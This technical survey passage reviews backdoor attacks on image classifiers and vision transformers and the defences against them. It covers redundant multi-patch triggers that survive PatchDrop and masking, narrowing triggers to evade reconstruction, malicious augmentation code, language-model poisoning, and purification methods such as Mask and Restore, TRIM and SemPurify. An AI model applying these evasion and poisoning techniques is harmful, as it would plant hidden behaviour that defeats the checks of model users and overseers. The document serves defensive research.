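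Turner and colleagues did not test occlusion, but the geometry is similar. The 16×16 Cutout box from the earlier calculation can touch only one corner of a 32×32 picture, so at least three of the four corner copies always remain untouched. A square CutMix box would have to replace the whole picture to hide two corners completely. CutMix still mixes the labels, so repeating the trigger should hinder removal more than it hinders dilution. None of the CutMix experiments described earlier compares one copy of a trigger with several.

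When this failure occurs in a test, the attack success rate stays level or rises after the defender turns the augmentation on. A tester who plants only one corner patch will miss it, so at least one test trigger should appear in several places. The trigger's strength at test time also matters. Turner and colleagues poisoned data with a faint version of the four-corner pattern as well. For every target class where the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength pattern succeeded almost always. Testing only the faint version would have made the backdoor look much weaker than it was.

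### Redundant triggers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square tiles and lets information from each tile influence all the others. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defences that work well on convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18, do much worse on these models. *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer whose backdoor responds when at least two of three small patches are present. If all three are present, covering any one of them does not stop the attack.

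They tested it against PatchDrop, a defence that divides each incoming picture into an 8×8 grid and blanks random cells. The table shows the results, in percentages, when PatchDrop only blanked cells before the model classified each picture.

| Cells blanked | Clean accuracy | ASR, two patches | ASR, three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 98.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 97.6 |
| 30 | 74.9 | 49.1 | 79.0 |
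| 50 | 69.6 | 24.6 | 50.1 |

These rates are almost exactly what chance predicts. If each patch survives with probability p, the backdoor still works with probability

`two patches: p²`

`three patches: 3p²(1 - p) + p³`

With half the cells blanked, p is 0.5, and the formulas give attack success rates of 25% without a spare patch and 50% with one. Blanking therefore lowers the success rate only by deleting patches. Similar arithmetic should apply to occlusion boxes placed on poisoned training images, although Shen and colleagues did not test occlusion during training.

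PatchDrop normally works as a filter that classifies each picture 20 times with a tenth of the cells blanked and rejects the picture if the label changes too often. Used this way, it left the ASR at 93.1% for two patches and 100% for three. It rejected 9% of clean pictures but only 6% of those with two patches and none with three, so triggered pictures looked more stable than clean ones. A defender who sees that pattern in a test has good reason to suspect a redundant trigger.

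*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a defence that covers the area that most influences the prediction with a black square. The defender must know the trigger's approximate size. When Shen and colleagues applied this defence, the attack success rate fell to 14.4% for two patches but stayed at 98.8% for three.

The attacker in this study changed the model's weights directly, so there was no poisoned training set to augment. The defender could still try to repair the model, but Shen and colleagues tested only pruning followed by one epoch of fine-tuning on intact images at a very low learning rate. The attack success rate stayed at 92.5% and 100%. In *NNoculation*, fine-tuning with added noise and a higher learning rate worked much better than plain fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show how well fine-tuning on occluded images would work.

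### Near-copies of the trigger with correct labels

A backdoor usually responds to many variations of its trigger. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping*, measure this tolerance with the trigger effective radius:

`r = average over triggered pictures x' of the smallest |e| for which f(x' + e) ≠ f(x')`

Here e is a change confined to the trigger's pixels. A large radius means the trigger still works after considerable damage. Backdoors have often been found to tolerate more noise on the trigger than the model's ordinary classification tolerates on its own features.

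This tolerance helps defenders who reconstruct the trigger, because the search can start far from the real pattern and still reach it. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well *Neural Cleanse* detected the backdoored models. A narrow backdoor is harder to find, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker can narrow one by including slightly altered triggers with correct labels in the poisoned data. The exact trigger still worked, but the reconstruction methods they tested no longer recovered it.

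This superficially resembles the exposure that makes occlusion augmentation useful, since in both cases the network trains on patches that come with correct labels. But the attacker keeps the exact trigger in the data with the target label, alongside near-copies that carry the true label. The network can fit all of these pictures only by responding to the exact pattern and ignoring the near-copies. A defender's random patches cover a much wider range and are meant to teach the network that patches in general don't predict the class. With CutMix, the patches may also include the trigger itself.

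Unlike near-copies, ordinary augmentation tends to broaden the backdoor. It alters a poisoned picture but keeps the attacker's label, so the model also learns to associate damaged versions of the trigger with the target class. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues describe their method as working in the opposite way to augmentation training.

The comparison suggests that defenders who train on suspect data could narrow the backdoor instead of removing it if their patches closely resemble the trigger but never match it, and the real trigger stays in the data with its false label. No experiment described here tests this. It is less likely when defenders repair a trained network by fine-tuning it on clean pictures, because none of those pictures pairs the trigger with the target label. But if the backdoor is already narrow, an approximate patch may not activate the backdoor's neurons at all, leaving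 little for fine-tuning to correct.

To check whether the defence has only narrowed a backdoor, a tester can plant a known trigger, apply the defence and measure the ASR for the exact trigger and for slightly altered versions. If the exact trigger succeeds 95% of the time and the altered ones 5%, the backdoor remains but has narrowed. A reconstruction that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean. Narrowing also has a drawback for the attacker. A printed sticker looks slightly different in each photograph, so a very narrow backdoor would probably be unreliable in front of a camera.

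*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a related effect in language models, where adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone planted a backdoor once the training data also included clean examples of the same kind. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format but lacked the trigger and the attacker's chosen behaviour. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples associates the behaviour with the task, whereas adding clean examples teaches it that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The result may not transfer to image classifiers, because their other classes already supply much of that contrast.

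### An attacker who knows the augmentation

Borgnia and colleagues tested attackers who prepare for a specific augmentation, though not with backdoors. The attacker makes faint changes to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that the network misclassifies only one chosen picture, without a trigger. The prepared attacker computes these changes using a network trained with the defender's augmentation. The table gives percentages.

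| Training | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45 | 72 | 91.50 |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5 | 55 | 87.45 |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.05 |

Four-picture mixup looked almost perfect against an attacker who didn't know about it, but it weakened the most when the attacker prepared for it. MaxUp with Cutout worked best against the prepared attacker but lowered clean accuracy by about six points. The only other defence in the comparison adds noise to the training updates. At its stronger setting, it let the prepared attacker succeed 40% of the time and lowered accuracy to 81.62%, both worse than MaxUp's results.

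CutMix is the odd case, because the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 60% when the attacker knew about it. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the attacker can't predict where the box will fall. That could explain why preparation doesn't help, but not why it would hurt. The drop is more likely due to chance, since they report averages over 20 runs, and the difference would be only 15 successes against 12. The 81.25% for Cutout can't come from 20 yes-or-no results, so at least one row must use a different count.

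The ranking of the augmentations shouldn't be applied to backdoors, because mixup did better than CutMix here against an unprepared attacker, whereas CutMix was clearly better against small patch triggers. The gap between the two columns of success rates is more useful, since it shows how far a test with an unprepared attacker can overstate a defence. *NNoculation* has the closest test with a real backdoor, in which the attacker prepared for the defender's noise, and the results were mixed.

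### Trusting the augmentation code

Malicious augmentation code can plant a backdoor even when the original dataset is clean, as Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Augmentation Backdoors*. Many teams download their augmentation code and never read it. Inspecting the stored images does not reveal the attack, because the altered images exist only during training.

CutMix is one of the augmentation routines that Rance and colleagues compromised, and the trigger is the CutMix operation itself. On CIFAR-10, the network's clean accuracy was about 94.5%, the same as with unmodified code, but it assigned more than 99% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class. Rance and colleagues expect augmentation to be a weaker defence against such attacks, because a later transformation doesn't undo the malicious one.

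They suggest reading the library's code and checking the labels it produces. Checking labels is harder with CutMix because the genuine version also changes them, but a defender can recompute the correct label from the two original labels and the area of the box, then compare. These checks aren't always enough. One of their attacks hides in the weights of a network that generates new training pictures, and another leaves every label correct and produces only pictures that the genuine routine could have produced.

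Cutout and CutMix need only a few lines of code, so the simplest precaution is to write them in-house. A team that prefers a library can check it against a short reference version by giving both the same random numbers and comparing the outputs. The random numbers should come from outside the library, because an attacker who controls them can choose which alterations the network trains on.

### Hiding parts of each picture at run time

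A defender who can't rule out a surviving backdoor can also check or alter each image before the model classifies it. This works on a model the defender can't retrain, and it deals with the trigger the attacker actually uses. But it adds computation to every prediction and leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who runs a copy without this step has no protection.

PatchDrop comes from Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2023), who paired it with a method called PatchShuffle. The two look for opposite signs:

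- PatchDrop looks for local triggers. A transformer can usually recognise an object with a few tiles missing, but the attack fails if the trigger's tile disappears. A label that changes often is therefore suspicious.
- PatchShuffle looks for global triggers. Rearranging the tiles destroys the object but leaves much of a global trigger intact, so a label that hardly ever changes is suspicious.

The defender sets both thresholds using fewer than 1,000 clean images. The table compares a transformer (ViT) with ResNet-18 on two triggers, a small patch and a reflection over the whole image. It gives the percentage of triggered images caught and the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

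| Pictures and network | Patch, caught | Patch, false alarms | Reflection, caught | Reflection, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 90.1 | 0.5 | 90.0 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.8 | 10.7 | 48.9 | 10.7 |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 94.9 | 1.2 | 84.1 | 4.4 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 93.8 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 3.4 |
| TinyImageNet, ViT | 95.8 | 35.3 | 90.9 | 12.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.0 | 43.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

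Doan and colleagues report a false alarm rate below 3% for patch triggers on transformers, but their own figure for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, is 35%. A system with that many false alarms is hardly usable. The results for ResNet-18 are weaker mainly because the defence catches fewer reflections and flags more clean pictures in the patch tests.

The same check can clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 50 epochs, used it to remove suspicious pictures and retrained on the rest. The patch trigger's success rate on the transformer fell to 0.5% for traffic signs and 10% for CIFAR-10. The 10% is probably the share of test pictures that really belong to the target class, so the backdoor was essentially gone. Clean accuracy changed by about one point or less, but ResNet-18 lost 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 because the filter also removed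 many clean pictures. Occlusion during training keeps every picture but doesn't identify the poisoned ones.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, try to recover the correct label instead of rejecting the picture. They use a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. Their method divides the picture into 14×14 tiles, then repeatedly hides a random 75% of them and fills them in. It scores a tile as suspicious if the tile looks very different from its reconstruction or if hiding it changes the model's answer. It then refines the scores by favouring groups of adjoining tiles, replaces the most suspicious tiles and classifies the result. The method needs no clean data and no access to the model beyond its predicted labels.

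The next table compares it with PatchCleanser, which covers the picture with two rounds of rectangular masks, and with a variant that Sun and colleagues adjusted to do better on triggered pictures. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over several patch triggers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, triggered | 100 ImageNet classes, clean | 100 ImageNet classes, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
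| None | 93.3 | 0.9 | 82.3 | 0.2 |
| PatchCleanser | 89.9 | 43.9 | 78.9 | 43.4 |
| PatchCleanser variant | 57.6 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 78.0 |
| Mask and Restore | 92.7 | 91.1 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

On CIFAR-10, Mask and Restore recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy with almost no drop in clean accuracy. On the ImageNet photographs, it lowers clean accuracy by 13 points and is more accurate on triggered pictures than on clean ones, probably because it replaces part of the object when there is no trigger.

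Mask and Restore also works against triggers that are repeated within a picture. On traffic signs with a checkerboard in all four corners, it raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 5% to about 93%. PatchCleanser left that attack's success rate at 99.9%, because it is designed for triggers that one small rectangle can cover. Triggers that vary from picture to picture were harder for Mask and Restore, which left attack success rates of 10% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 27% on traffic signs. Sun and colleagues designed the method for local triggers only, and suggest altering the whole picture first if the trigger may be global.

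### Purifying larger and more varied triggers

TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), uses regions that follow the shapes in the picture instead of the fixed tiles. It fills in one region at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes. It then replaces all the regions that changed the answer and classifies the picture again. To avoid erasing the main object, it skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture.

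Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.9% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten ImageNet classes, the ASR fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. Excluding one ImageNet attack that succeeded only 10.5% of the time without any defence, the ASR fell from 95.5% to 4.8%. Triggers of 7×7 pixels were easier to remove than the usual 3×3 ones, leaving an average ASR of 1.1%. Occlusion during training depends on the defender's choice of box size and filling, whereas TRIM adapts to the regions it finds.

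TRIM does worst against triggers computed separately for each picture, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. It can also miss a weak trigger when a stronger one is present, because removing the weak one leaves the answer unchanged. This doesn't always happen, since the attack success rate still fell to 3.5% when a picture contained two triggers. But a backdoor that needs any two of three patches should be a serious problem for TRIM when all three are present, because removing any one would leave the two it needs. Testing TRIM against such a backdoor would be a useful addition to the published tests.

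Speed is another limit. A diffusion model, which generates realistic replacements, takes about seven seconds to fill in the regions of an ImageNet photograph. A simple fill takes a fraction of a second but is better suited to small pictures. TRIM stores the regions it has already judged, so after 1,000 ImageNet photographs it has to fill in only 28% of them.

Abbasi and colleagues point out that methods which locate a trigger and fill it in can mistake legitimate but unusual inputs for attacks, and that an attacker can evade them by designing a trigger that doesn't stand out. These methods also assume that the trigger is confined to one area, but a faint overlay or a warp is not.

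*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole picture instead of trying to locate the trigger. A separate image-tagging model first lists what the picture shows ("church", "tower", "sky") and records finer visual features. The method then blurs or otherwise degrades the whole picture to damage any trigger. Finally, an image generator restores the picture, guided by the tags, the recorded features and the degraded version. Yu and colleagues tested the method on triggers made of random patches, faint noise, cartoon overlays and warps, and report that it reliably removes backdoors from classifiers, CLIP-style models and a network that enlarges pictures.

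This covers the global triggers that boxes and masks miss, but it depends on the tagging model, which Yu and colleagues assume has no backdoor of its own. In their example, a patch that made the classifier label a church as a dog did not cause the tagger to list a dog. Triggers that are recognisable objects are harder to remove. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the tagger may list them as part of the scene, and the generator could then restore them.
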